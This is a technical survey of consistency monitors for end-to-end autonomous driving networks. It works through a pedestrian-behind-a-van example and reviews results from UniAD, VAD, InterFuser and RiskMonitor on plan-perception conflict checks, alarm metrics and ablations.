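# Consistency monitoring for end-to-end driving models without perception outputs

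## End-to-end driving models and what a consistency check needs

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network trained as one system to turn sensor data into a plan, which is the vehicle's future path with timing. The model outputs a new plan at each step (some models output steering and braking commands directly). The older design, the modular stack, is a chain of separate perception, prediction, planning and control components with defined outputs between them. A common protection for either design is a consistency monitor, which compares two signals that should agree while the vehicle drives and raises an alarm when they do not. A fallback then takes over, either a simpler controller or a manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. Computer engineers have worked on the same idea since the late 1960s, studying how processors can test one another's results. A second signal is hard to find for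 an end-to-end model because the model need not output anything except its plan.

### A pedestrian behind a parked van

A car travels at 40 km/h, about 11 metres a second, along a street with a van parked at the kerb. A pedestrian steps out from behind the van, 25 metres ahead. At constant speed, the car would reach her in a little over two seconds.

In a modular stack, the perception component reports an object list, which gives the position, size, class and speed of each surrounding road user. The pedestrian's entry might place her 25 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right, walking left at 1.5 metres a second. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, sort the tests a monitor can run into four classes. The monitor can check that the pedestrian appears in the obstacle lists from both the camera and the lidar (a laser scanner). It can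 compare successive lists, since road users move at bounded speed. If her entry jumps four metres in a tenth of a second, at least one of the two entries is wrong. A fusion component, which merges several sensors' reports into one estimate, can test that estimate against each report. The simplest test checks whether an input lies in a physically possible range. The monitor can also check the car's plan against the object list. In the time the car needs to cover the 25 metres, the pedestrian walks about 3.4 metres, which puts her in front of the car.

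Safety arguments usually rest on this perception interface because it lets engineers write a testable requirement for perception, such as reporting every pedestrian within 50 metres, and then argue separately that the planner avoids whatever is on the list. This pairing of an assumption with a guarantee is called a contract. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) notes that traditional safety monitors also rely on this interface, since they check the system's decisions and often take perception's estimate of the surroundings for granted.

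Suppose the same car instead uses an end-to-end model that outputs only a plan, and the plan runs straight down the lane at 11 metres a second. A monitor can check that the path stays on the road and that the car is physically able to follow it, and the plan passes both checks. But the plan alone does not show whether the network computed nothing about the pedestrian, located her but wrongly predicted that she would stop, or located her but gave her no weight in the planning layers.

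A sensible plan is weak evidence that the model has detected its surroundings. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, cites earlier findings that models can do well on recorded drives by relying on the vehicle's own speed and motion while making little use of the cameras. On an empty street, that shortcut produces good plans.

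### What end-to-end models expose at run time

The label "end-to-end" covers very different systems. Guan and colleagues apply it to any system whose training optimises the whole mapping from driving inputs to a final driving action or plan. They include systems with a lot of internal structure, such as top-down maps of the scene or separate tokens for lanes and vehicles. *Less is More* (2025) notes that most end-to-end systems still reconstruct the environment through perception modules. Many of them are therefore not fully opaque, and someone building a monitor should check which outputs the deployed version still computes.

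The most open models have perception heads, branches trained to output objects, lanes or occupied space from the network's latent representation (the internal numbers it computes between input and output, which have no fixed human meaning). *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, a network of this type that detects and tracks road users, maps lanes, forecasts motion and occupancy, and plans. *VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) represents lanes and road users as vectors, where earlier models used dense grids. The newer *UniTeD* (2026) also has this design. It produces perception and plan in a single generative process and reports its motion-prediction error alongside its driving scores. For the pedestrian scene, a UniAD-like model can supply something close to the modular stack's object list, but the list and the plan come from the same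 network and largely the same features.

A head in the research code may be missing from the model that runs in the car. Guan and colleagues distinguish auxiliary supervision, which shapes the network during training and can then be removed, from an auxiliary interface, which remains visible while the vehicle drives. Speed is a strong reason to drop heads. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports that detection and tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and occupancy together took 71.8% of UniAD's run time. The paper's own model, UAD, replaces these with lighter modules and ran in 138 milliseconds, against 465 for UniAD. A car at 40 km/h travels about 3.6 metres in the time saved. Removing a head that is only a side branch leaves the plan unchanged, but UniAD corrects its plan against its own occupancy output, so removing that output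 would change the driving.

Other models output only a plan, or a plan and controls. A clear example is TCP, a 2022 model that many later studies use as a baseline. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), which builds on TCP, describes how TCP works. One encoder processes the front camera image and another processes the vehicle's measurements. One branch then forecasts waypoints, another forecasts control commands for several steps, and a weighted mix of the two drives the car. TCP's original paper, *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2022), shows a network layout with a small head that outputs a single number for speed, but no head for pedestrians.

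Plan-only models have become more common and much stronger, largely because of cost. *EponaV2* (2026) names the expense of labelling objects by hand as the main obstacle to training on more data, and "perception-free" models avoid that labelling. *DriveZero* (2026) takes its visual features from general-purpose vision models, with no detection, segmentation, lane or depth labels. It generates several candidate trajectories and ranks them with a learned scoring head. *GGDriver* (2026) also trains without perception labels and scores its own candidates. A monitor for such a model may therefore have more than one plan to work with, if the supplier exposes the candidates and their scores. "Perception-free" models can also still output information about the scene, because the term refers to their training labels. *EponaV2*, for example, predicts future depth and semantic maps (maps that assign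 each point a category such as road or vehicle).

Vision-language-action models output text as well as a plan. They build on a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and writes language. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presented the best-documented example, from NVIDIA. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the model takes in images from several cameras, the vehicle's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a short "chain of causation" linking a driving decision to its causes. A separate component, the action expert, then turns random noise step by step into acceleration and curvature values, which determine the trajectory. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) lists human-readable reasoning messages among the outputs at run time. In the pedestrian scene, a monitor could compare a sentence about yielding to her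 with a plan that does not slow down. However, the action expert has access to the language model's internal state for the images and the prompt as well as for the written text, and the architecture does not force the plan to follow the sentence. NVIDIA's developers therefore added a reinforcement-learning stage to align the two.

With access to the network's internals, an engineer can also freeze the model and train a probe, a small additional network, to predict some quantity from the latent representation, such as whether someone is standing in the lane. Decoded perception means the output of a perception head or such a probe.

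### Three faults and five comparisons

Three kinds of fault matter most for the car and the pedestrian. The latent representation may hold no usable trace of her, or it may hold one that the planning layers don't use. The third kind starts with an input unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues give the examples of snow or fog, an overturned truck, and a dog crossing the road when the model has no category for dogs. Antonante and colleagues cite a 2020 crash in Taiwan in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect an overturned truck. When they rebuilt the scene in simulation, it also caused accidents with Apollo, an open-source modular stack. An unfamiliar input can lead to either of the other faults or to no fault at all. Ferreira and colleagues point out that some unfamiliar data are safe and some familiar data are dangerous.

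Comparing two signals reveals a fault only if the fault changes one signal but not the other. The entries below are based on how much computation the two signals share, and measured performance can be worse.

| The plan compared with | Object not perceived | Object perceived but ignored by the planner | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception decoded from the same model | Mostly blind: the object is missing from both signals | The natural target: a decoded pedestrian stands on the planned path | Unreliable: both signals come from the same distorted features |
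| A separate perception system (no shared network weights) | Catches it if the separate system detects the object | Catches it, without showing that the planner was at fault | Catches it if the separate system copes, for example through another type of sensor |
| The plan of a second driving stack | Catches it if the second stack reacts to the object | Catches it if the second stack reacts to the object | Partial: similar training data can make both fail together |
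| Earlier or alternative plans from the same model | Blind to a steady miss; may react if detection flickers | Blind if every plan ignores the object | Possible: plans may jump or scatter |
| Reasoning the model writes out | Blind if the text omits the object too | Catches it if the text mentions the object and the plan does not respond | Weak: the text can stay fluent and wrong |

In principle, the separate perception system works with the widest range of models, both plan-only models and those with heads. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attached one such monitor to TCP, UniAD and VAD. The drawback is that the second perception system makes errors of its own. The written-reasoning row needs the most caution, because text and plan can diverge in ordinary driving. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) found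 that the left or right manoeuvre stated in a model's text does not reliably predict the side on which its trajectory ends, and that models differ sharply in this. If a model's text and trajectory often disagree, many alarms would be unrelated to danger.

No row shows which of the two signals is wrong. Antonante and colleagues use a result from the diagnosis of multiprocessor computers that when *n* units test one another, the results are guaranteed to identify every faulty unit only if at most (*n* − 1)/2 of them are faulty. With two units the limit is one half, so even a single fault can't be located with certainty. A monitor that compares a plan with one other signal can detect that something has gone wrong, but the fallback has to be safe whichever signal was at fault. Agreement is also limited evidence that both signals are right, because they can share an error.

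### Terms for judging a monitor

Most monitors compute a disagreement score at each moment and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The examples below use a test set of 10,000 moments, 100 of them dangerous, and a monitor that raises 150 alarms, 60 of them at dangerous moments.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The monitor's signal that the disagreement exceeds the threshold | The plan crosses the pedestrian's position and the monitor triggers braking |
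| False alarm | An alarm at a harmless moment | 90 of the 150 alarms |
| Precision | The share of alarms that are correct | 60 of 150, or 40% |
| Recall | The share of dangerous moments that set off an alarm | 60 of 100, or 60% |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | The chance that a random dangerous moment scores higher than a random harmless one, whatever the threshold | At 0.9 the dangerous moment scores higher in nine pairs out of ten |
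| Average precision (close to the area under the precision-recall curve) | Precision averaged over all levels of recall | Random scores would get about 0.01 here, the share of dangerous moments |
| Open-loop test | A test on recorded drives, where the plan changes nothing | The recorded car brakes for the pedestrian whatever the model plans |
| Closed-loop test | A test in which the vehicle follows the plan and the scene responds | In a simulator the car drives on and hits her, or the alarm stops it in time |

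AUROC can make a monitor look better than it is when danger is rare, as it is on the road. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 dangerous moments and raises a false alarm at 5% of 9,900 harmless ones. That is a strong point on the ROC curve, but it means 495 false alarms for 90 correct ones, a precision of about 15%. Ferreira and colleagues recommend the precision-recall measure when the numbers of dangerous and harmless moments differ greatly.

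All of these figures depend on what the testers count as dangerous. Some studies test whether a monitor flags unfamiliar inputs, and others test whether it flags actual errors. Ferreira and colleagues argue for errors, since unfamiliarity is an ambiguous target. A predicted path always deviates somewhat from the path a human drove, so testers must also decide how many metres of deviation, or what predicted collision, makes a plan a failure. Two monitors tested against different definitions are hard to compare, even when both have an AUROC of 0.9.

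The two kinds of test also measure different things. With a recording of the van scene, testers can check whether the alarm came, but not whether the model's next plan, a fraction of a second later, would have braked anyway, or whether the fallback would have stopped the car in time. Ferreira and colleagues cite a comparison in which simulation exposed several safety violations that offline tests had missed. However, results from CARLA, the simulator most research uses, hold for its artificial streets and may not transfer to real ones. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, falls between the two kinds of test. It scores plans on real recordings for safety, progress and comfort, but the other road users do not react to the car. *DriveZero* scored 94.8 on it, the same as the human driver. This is good evidence about its plans in recorded traffic, but much weaker evidence about what it would do when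 a pedestrian and the car react to each other.

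## Checking the plan against perception decoded from the same model

The easiest second signal to obtain for an end-to-end driving model comes from the model itself. A monitor checks for conflicts between the plan and the objects that a perception head or a probe reads out of the same network. This check is suited to a common fault, in which the planner ignores an object that the network has located. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, examined the moments when four models planned to hit another road user or pass within a metre of one. In 71% to 85% of those moments, the model had detected that road user.

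### From decoded objects to an alarm

An engineer first chooses what to decode. Boxes around road users are easy to test against a plan, but a box head detects only the classes in its training labels. An occupancy grid avoids this limit because it can mark a cell as occupied without classifying what is in it. *Scene as Occupancy* (2023) used each format to filter candidate trajectories. The collision rate at three seconds was 1.50% with error-free boxes and 1.30% with error-free occupancy. The paper links this modest gain partly to background objects that boxes leave out.

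Neither format covers a car that leaves the road. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six published end-to-end models on turns in three photorealistic simulators. In nine of ten failed turns, the car hit no other vehicle. Depending on the simulator, 38% to 48% of the failures ended with the car off the road. A monitor for these failures has to decode lanes or the drivable area, and decoded maps also contain errors. *UncAD* (2025) therefore accounts for the decoded map's uncertainty in planning. Adding this method to VAD reduced the share of plans that conflicted with the drivable area from 1.39% to 0.80%.

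The monitor also needs predicted motion. The pedestrian is still beside the car's path when she first appears, so a check against her current position finds nothing wrong. Most models forecast several possible paths for each road user, each with a probability. Testing the plan against only the most likely path will miss a crash on the others, but testing it against all of them will raise more false alarms.

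The next choice is whether to decode perception with a head or a probe. A probe suits a driving model that engineers have already tested, because it leaves the model unchanged, but it can decode only the information that training left in the representation. With either one, engineers need separate tests to find out whether the planner uses the decoded information.

The engineer then puts the plan and the decoded objects into one coordinate frame. This takes care because models express predicted motion differently. Xiong and colleagues attached one collision rule to four models and found that some output offsets from an object's centre and others output the movement from step to step, with different axes and time bases. To check their conversions, they replaced the predicted boxes with the recorded future ones and the planned heading with the recorded one, and confirmed that the rule then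 gave the right answer on every validation sample. When a planned step was shorter than 0.1 metres, its direction was mostly noise and would have made the car's box spin, so they kept the previous heading. When the car stood still, UniAD's tracker sometimes reported the car itself as another vehicle, which produced a spurious overlap in 22 harmless samples.

The overlap rule places the car's box at each planned waypoint and each decoded object at the position the model predicts for that time, then adds up the overlaps. Xiong and colleagues use a car 4.08 metres long and 1.85 metres wide, a safety margin of 1.0 metre, and six time steps from 0.5 to 3 seconds ahead.

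In the pedestrian scene, the origin is at the centre of the car, with *x* pointing forward and *y* to the left. The pedestrian starts at (25, −3), and her box is 0.6 metres square. As before, she moves at 1.5 metres a second and the car at 11.

| Time ahead | Car's box covers *x* from | Pedestrian's centre | Gap between the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 14.5 to 18.5 m | (25, −0.75) | 6.2 m |
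| 2.0 s | 20.0 to 24.0 m | (25, 0) | 0.7 m |
| 2.5 s | 25.5 to 29.5 m | (25, 0.75) | 0.2 m |
| 3.0 s | 31.0 to 35.0 m | (25, 1.5) | 5.7 m |

The boxes do not touch at any step, yet the car would hit her at about 2.1 seconds. The car moves 5.5 metres between steps but is only 4.1 metres long, so the collision falls between two samples. With the margin, the rule still returns a positive score, because the gap is under a metre at both 2.0 and 2.5 seconds. In this geometry the margin is enough up to about 48 km/h. Above that speed, a monitor should interpolate between waypoints.

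The last step is to set the alarm threshold. A monitor can trigger on any overlap at all or only on a larger one.

### Two early designs that changed the driving directly

The first well-known systems to check the plan for safety against perception decoded from the same model fed the result straight into the controls, with no separate alarm.

*Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents InterFuser, which fuses three cameras and a lidar. It outputs ten waypoints and an "object density map", a grid of one-metre cells in front of and beside the car. Each cell holds seven numbers: the probability that it contains an object, and the object's offset from the cell's centre, box size, heading and speed. The network also reports the state of the traffic light, any stop sign ahead and whether the car is at a junction.

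InterFuser turns this map into a list of objects by accepting a cell if its probability exceeds a high threshold, or if it exceeds a lower threshold and is also the highest among its neighbours. For example, the network may be confident that somebody is near the van but unsure exactly where, and so spread the probability over several neighbouring cells. A high threshold alone would miss her, and a low one alone would report her several times. A tracker records how each object has moved and predicts its future motion with a moving average.

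InterFuser uses the waypoints for steering and intervenes only on speed. It uses the forecast positions to calculate how far the car can safely travel by each future moment, then finds the desired speed within those limits with a small linear programme. The car makes an emergency stop if the traffic light is not green or there is a stop sign ahead.

Shao and colleagues tested the system with and without this safety controller on long routes in the CARLA simulator. The controller raised the driving score, which combines progress with a penalty for violations, from 43.9 to 51.6. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 0.02 per kilometre to zero, and collisions with vehicles fell from 0.13 to 0.09, although the drop in vehicle collisions was smaller than the spread between runs. Red-light violations fell the most, from 0.10 to 0.02 per kilometre, so part of the benefit came from the traffic-light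 rule rather than the object map. However, the share of the route completed also dropped, from 96.3% to 88.9%. *InterFuserDVS* (2026) still uses the density map for collision checking.

Hu and colleagues took a different route with UniAD. Its occupancy head predicts which grid cells other road users will fill at each future step. When the car drives, an optimiser adjusts the plan to minimise a cost with two terms:

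cost(τ) = λ₁ · (distance from τ to the original plan) + λ₂ · Σ exp(−|τₜ − c|² / 2σ²) / (σ√2π)

Here τ is the adjusted plan and τₜ is its position at step *t*. The sum runs over the steps and over every occupied cell *c* within a set distance of τₜ. The first term keeps the plan close to the network's original output, and the second moves each waypoint away from occupied cells, more strongly at shorter distances. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two. Because both terms are penalties, the plan with the lowest total can still pass through an occupied cell if a detour would be penalised more. There is no term for the drivable area, although UniAD decodes that too.

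The effect of this step depends heavily on the situation. NeuroNCAP is a closed-loop simulator that renders camera images from real recordings and puts another road user on a collision course. Xiong and colleagues reprint its developers' results for UniAD with and without the occupancy step. For a stationary obstacle, the step cut the collision rate from 87.8% to 34.8%. For an oncoming vehicle, the rate fell only from 98.4% to 92.4%, and for one approaching from the side, from 79.6% to 78.8%. The step may have done so little for moving obstacles because the network must forecast their occupancy correctly as well as detect them.

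When Gao and colleagues scored UniAD's turns, the car left the road in 50% of them in one simulator, 52% in another and 36% in a third. At-fault collisions ended between 4% and 9% of turns. These figures do not isolate the effect of the occupancy step, but no obstacle term in the cost can correct a plan for leaving the road.

*Risk-Aware Occupancy for Safety-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), which uses decoded occupancy to aid planning, reports an average collision rate of 0.26%, against 0.40% for the earlier model GenAD. Another common counting method gives 0.08% and 0.17% for the same two systems, so collision rates from different papers are comparable only if they use the same method. A lower collision rate is also weak evidence of how well a system monitors its plans, because a system that quietly adjusts its own plan does not record how often it intervened without cause.

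### RiskMonitor: a trained check on the model's own plan

RiskMonitor, from Xiong and colleagues, is the most thoroughly tested monitor of this type. Developers already train models such as UniAD and VAD with a collision loss, a penalty that is above zero when the planned path comes too close to where another road user actually went. The loss depends on the recorded future, so it isn't available while driving. RiskMonitor is a small network that predicts this loss from what the driving model has computed so far, and the driving model stays frozen.

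The label to be predicted is whether the collision loss is above zero. Xiong and colleagues discarded the size of the loss because it sums the overlap between boxes and ignores speed, so a larger value does not mean a worse crash. They set the safety margin at 1.0 metre and computed the label on the plan before UniAD's occupancy step adjusted it. By this definition, 7.4% to 8.1% of the scored moments count as collisions, depending on the model. UniAD's own measure, which counts overlapping boxes after the occupancy step, gives a collision rate of 0.61% at three seconds. Many of the "collisions" in the following results are therefore probably close passes.

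The researchers built two versions. The token-only version reads vectors that the driving model computes just before its outputs, namely a planning token for the car and motion tokens for the other road users. One attention layer weighs the motion tokens by their relevance to the plan, and a small network turns the result into a probability. The geometry version adds 119 numbers for each road user. Most of them give its predicted displacement from the car at each of the six steps, in the most likely future and in all six forecast futures. The rest give its size, heading, class, position and detection score, and the probability of each future. A second output scores every road user separately and adds the highest score to the total, because hitting any one of them is a collision.

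Xiong and colleagues trained both versions on 700 scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of real drives, and tested them on 150 others. They attached each version to UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive, another end-to-end model. They mainly compared the two versions with the overlap rule, applied to each model's own detections and most likely forecasts.

| Driving model | Overlap rule: AUROC / average precision | Token-only RiskMonitor | RiskMonitor with geometry |
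|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 78.6 / 36.6 | 82.4 / 36.0 | 90.3 / 61.8 |
| VAD | 71.6 / 37.9 | 85.1 / 40.2 | 90.7 / 51.0 |
| GenAD | 76.9 / 44.2 | 87.3 / 46.1 | 90.3 / 56.0 |
| SparseDrive | 77.8 / 47.5 | 87.6 / 46.0 | 90.8 / 54.6 |

All values are percentages, and random scores would get an average precision of about 8. The token-only version, a trained monitor that reads only the hidden vectors, ranks moments better overall than the rule on three of the four models. Its average precision does not differ significantly from the rule's on any of them, so on this measure it gains little over a rule that needs no training. The geometry version beats the rule significantly in AUROC on every model and in average precision on all but SparseDrive.

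Other baselines did worse. One treats all the forecast futures as a probability distribution and integrates it over the car's footprint. On UniAD it reached an average precision of 17.3, less than half the rule's. Another, which runs UniAD's planning head repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much the resulting plans vary, scored 11.6, barely above chance. A network that reads only the planning token, with no information about other road users, reached 31.3.

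In an ablation on UniAD that added components one at a time, explicit geometry raised average precision by about 17 points, and scoring each road user separately raised it by almost 9 more. Feeding the network the computed box overlap as an extra input did not help, presumably because it can work out the overlap from the positions.

### Why the overlap rule scores zero on so many collisions

The rule and the label apply the same test, but the label uses where the other road users actually went and the rule uses where the model predicted they would go. The conversion check confirmed that the rule would make no errors if the decoded objects, the forecasts and the car's planned heading were all perfect. Its errors therefore directly measure how far the decoded scene departs from the real one.

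When the rule returns a positive score, it is usually right. At 30% recall, its precision was 57% on UniAD and 77% on SparseDrive. A false alarm requires an error that places an object in the narrow strip the car will cover, at the half-second when the car would be there, and most position errors place the object elsewhere.

The same strictness makes the rule miss many collisions. Across the four models, its positive scores covered only 45% to 61% of them. All other moments score zero, so lowering the threshold cannot separate the dangerous ones from the harmless ones. At 70% recall, precision fell to between 11% and 19%, not far above the share of collisions in the data.

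Failed detection explains only some of these zeros. On VAD the rule scored zero for more than half the collisions, although VAD had detected the object in 71% of them. Suppose the network places the pedestrian correctly at (25, −3), but its most likely forecast has her waiting at the kerb. The edge of the car's box runs at *y* = −0.9 and her box begins at −2.7, so they are never closer than 1.8 metres. The score is zero even if another forecast has her crossing with a probability of 40%. The geometry version of RiskMonitor receives all six forecasts and their probabilities, so it can give such a scene an intermediate score. At a recall of 70%, its precision was between 37% and 43%.

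### False alarms per minute

Scores for single moments can mislead, since one dangerous situation produces several positive moments in a row. Xiong and colleagues therefore also counted events. An alarm event is an unbroken run of alarms, and it is false if no labelled collision occurs during it or within the next three seconds. A collision episode counts as detected if an alarm occurs during it or in the three seconds before it starts.

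At one false alarm every two minutes, the geometry version detected 34% to 54% of the episodes, depending on the driving model. At one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. For UniAD, the three monitors compare as follows.

| False alarms allowed | Overlap rule | Token-only RiskMonitor | RiskMonitor with geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every 120 s | 39% | 41% | 53% |
| One every 60 s | 68% | 56% | 69% |
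| One every 30 s | 75% | 68% | 84% |

At one false alarm a minute, the overlap rule does as well as the best learned monitor, within the uncertainty of the test. At higher false alarm rates, the rule has few cases with positive scores left to flag.

Drivers would not accept any of these rates. The test contains only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour, and Xiong and colleagues state that the results do not show that the monitors are ready for use. The models' plans also entered a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds, far more often than cars come close to crashing on real roads, so these figures need a separate correction before they can be applied there.

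### Braking when the monitor raises an alarm

Xiong and colleagues then ran UniAD in NeuroNCAP, with its occupancy step switched on, and let each monitor trigger the brakes. At the first alarm, the car braked to a standstill at up to 6 metres per second squared and did not resume driving. They tested 20 combinations of scene and scenario, with 50 runs each, and no learned monitor was tested on a scene it had been trained on.

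| Scenario | UniAD alone | With overlap rule | With token-only RiskMonitor | With geometry version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average collision rate | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The geometry version reduced the average collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. The overlap rule alone achieved about three quarters of that reduction without any training. Since the rule uses only UniAD's own detections and forecasts, these must often have contained the information needed to avoid a crash, even though UniAD's plan did not avoid it. The rule barely helped with oncoming vehicles, where the token-only version did best.

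NeuroNCAP had tested a simpler policy that brakes whenever UniAD detects an object in a corridor ahead of the car. Its collision rate was only 9.6% with stationary obstacles but 100% in the other two scenarios. An object approaching from the side enters the corridor too late for braking to prevent a crash, whereas a check against forecast motion can detect the conflict before the object gets there.

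Every scenario in this test ends in danger unless the car reacts, so the test doesn't penalize needless braking. On the scenes used to set the thresholds, the geometry version raised alarms on 6% to 20% of the harmless steps. A car that braked to a stop that often on an ordinary commute would be unusable and would endanger the traffic behind it. The test also covers only 14 scenes and one driving model.

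The learned versions have practical drawbacks too. The tokens vary from one recorded drive to another in ways unrelated to danger, and Xiong and colleagues warn that a monitor may perform worse on new sequences than on its training sequences. Attaching a monitor to another driving model requires finding the right internal values in that model's code, so a buyer who receives only the compiled model needs the supplier's help.

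### A missed pedestrian and a clean result

If UniAD's tracker fails to report the pedestrian in the street example with the van, the decoded scene contains only the van, five metres long and two metres wide, centred at (20, −3.2). The plan is unchanged. The van's near side lies at *y* = −2.2 and the car's right side at *y* = −0.9, so the gap never falls below 1.3 metres. The rule finds no overlap at any of the six steps and returns zero. The plan is therefore consistent with the decoded objects, even though the car hits the pedestrian at 2.1 seconds.

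Undetected objects accounted for 11% to 21% of the labelled collisions, depending on the driving model. RiskMonitor might still flag some of these collisions, because the hidden vectors can hold traces of an object that is missing from the list of detected objects. Xiong and colleagues measured this at a threshold that raised alarms on 10% of harmless moments. With UniAD, the geometry version flagged only 17.5% of the collisions with undetected objects, against 78.8% of those with detected ones. With VAD and SparseDrive, it flagged 75.0% and 77.6% of the collisions with undetected objects, about the same rates as for detected ones.

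The difference probably comes from what the monitor receives from each model. UniAD passes only the objects it tracks to its later layers, and the monitor receives nothing else about other road users. From VAD and SparseDrive, the monitor reads the 100 most confident candidates, including weak ones that would not make the final list. A supplier who exports the weak candidates as well as the confirmed objects therefore gives a monitor much more information. The UniAD figure is based on only about 40 samples, so its exact value is uncertain.

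The open-loop results for UniAD may also overstate the monitors' performance. UniAD tracked no vehicle in 1,369 of the 6,019 recorded moments, and Xiong and colleagues excluded those moments because the monitor had no tokens to read. In the closed-loop test, neither version of RiskMonitor raised an alarm at steps without any tracked object. A road with no tracked objects is therefore treated as safe, even if the tracker has failed.

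A miss may be temporary, though. The front of the car is 22.7 metres from the pedestrian when she appears, and braking from 11 metres per second at 6 metres per second squared takes about 10 metres. The car can still stop short of her if the tracker finds her within 1.1 seconds and the brakes respond at once. A monitor that runs every half second has two more chances to detect her in that time.

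## Testing whether decoded perception is what the planner relied on

If the planned path runs through a decoded pedestrian, there is reason to brake, whether or not the planning layers used her decoded position. Agreement between the plan and the decoded perception is harder to interpret. If the perception head places her correctly and the car slows down, an engineer can conclude that the car slowed because the network had located her, and that it will also slow for the next pedestrian the head reports, only if the planner uses the same information as the head. Any safety argument that runs from good decoded perception to good plans depends on this condition.

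A head or a probe can't show that the planner relied on the perception it decodes, because the planner may base its plan on something else, such as the car's own speed. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), a study of networks that solve route-planning problems, describes a two-step method for testing this kind of link. Researchers first train a probe to show that the information is present, then alter the network's internal values to see whether the output changes. The paper cites a study that used this method on the chess engine Leela Chess Zero and found that, in some positions, the engine's choice of move depended on an internal encoding of moves several turns ahead.

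For a driving model, engineers can remove the head, corrupt the input, or change the latent representation directly.

### Removing the head

The effect of removing a head depends on how the developers connected it. In UniAD, removing the occupancy output also removes the step that adjusts the plan. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on nuScenes, removing this step raised the average collision rate from 0.51% to 0.62% but cut the share of plans that touched the road boundary from 7.83% to 1.72%. The plan clearly depended on decoded occupancy, which improved it on the first measure and worsened it on the second.

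In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) started from UniAD and cut the connections between its modules one at a time. In their final design, the mapping, motion and occupancy heads run in parallel with the planner, and all of them use the same top-down grid of features. Switching off the other heads after training leaves the plan unchanged and makes the model 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. Removing a parallel head at run time therefore shows only that the planner does not receive its output. A monitor that reads such a head gets a separate interpretation of the grid, not the one the planner used.

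Weng and colleagues also removed tasks before training, and this made the plans worse. Leaving out the occupancy task increased the average distance between the plan and the human driver's path from 0.57 to 0.82 metres, and the share of plans that left the road from 0.32% to 4.19%. Leaving out motion prediction had a similar effect. Leaving out mapping did not worsen the distance or the collision rate, but it more than doubled the share of plans that left the road. The perception tasks had shaped the features that the planner uses, even though the planner did not take their outputs as input.

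They also tested what the planner loses when it receives decoded objects instead of the features. Its average error was 0.53 metres with the grid, 1.10 metres with the motion module's decoded boxes, and 0.54 metres with the same module's hidden vectors. The boxes, which a monitor would normally read, left out information that the planner needed.

All of these results come from open-loop tests. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the PARA-Drive design for closed-loop driving in CARLA. They kept object detection as a training task and dropped the others, which had shown no demonstrable benefit in their first closed-loop tests. The claim that a planner needs every perception task in training is therefore doubtful in closed-loop driving.

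### Corrupting the camera images

If the planner relies on what the cameras show, damage to the images should harm the plan about as much as it harms perception. Li and colleagues tested this on a version of VAD that feeds the car's own speed, acceleration and turning rate directly to the planner. They added artificial snow, fog, glare or rain to the images, or replaced the images with blank ones. Separately, they left the images intact and altered the speed given to the planner. The detection and map scores run from 0 to 100, and the plan results are averages over horizons of one, two and three seconds.

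| Input | Detection score | Map score | Distance from the human path | Plans that hit a road user | Plans that touch the road boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45.5 | 47.0 | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Glare | 41.7 | 38.3 | 0.44 m | 0.26% | 2.63% |
| Snow | 36.1 | 29.4 | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 2.82% |
| Fog | 34.3 | 29.4 | 0.45 m | 0.30% | 2.78% |
| Rain | 29.1 | 13.0 | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% |
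| Blank images | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed input halved | 45.5 | 47.0 | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed input raised by half | 45.5 | 47.0 | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |

Perception failed completely when the images were blank, but the plan's average distance from the human path changed by only 9 centimetres. Halving the speed input increased the error more than eightfold, even though it didn't affect perception. A small network that received only the car's motion and the driving command, without camera images, did about as well as VAD, with an error of 0.35 metres and a collision rate of 0.37%.

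For this model on this data, the decoded perception scores are almost useless for judging the quality of the plan. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever decoded perception degraded would do so throughout the rain test, although the plans hit road users no more often than in clear weather. A more dangerous error is possible in good weather, when the head decodes a full and accurate scene and an engineer may wrongly assume that the planner uses it.

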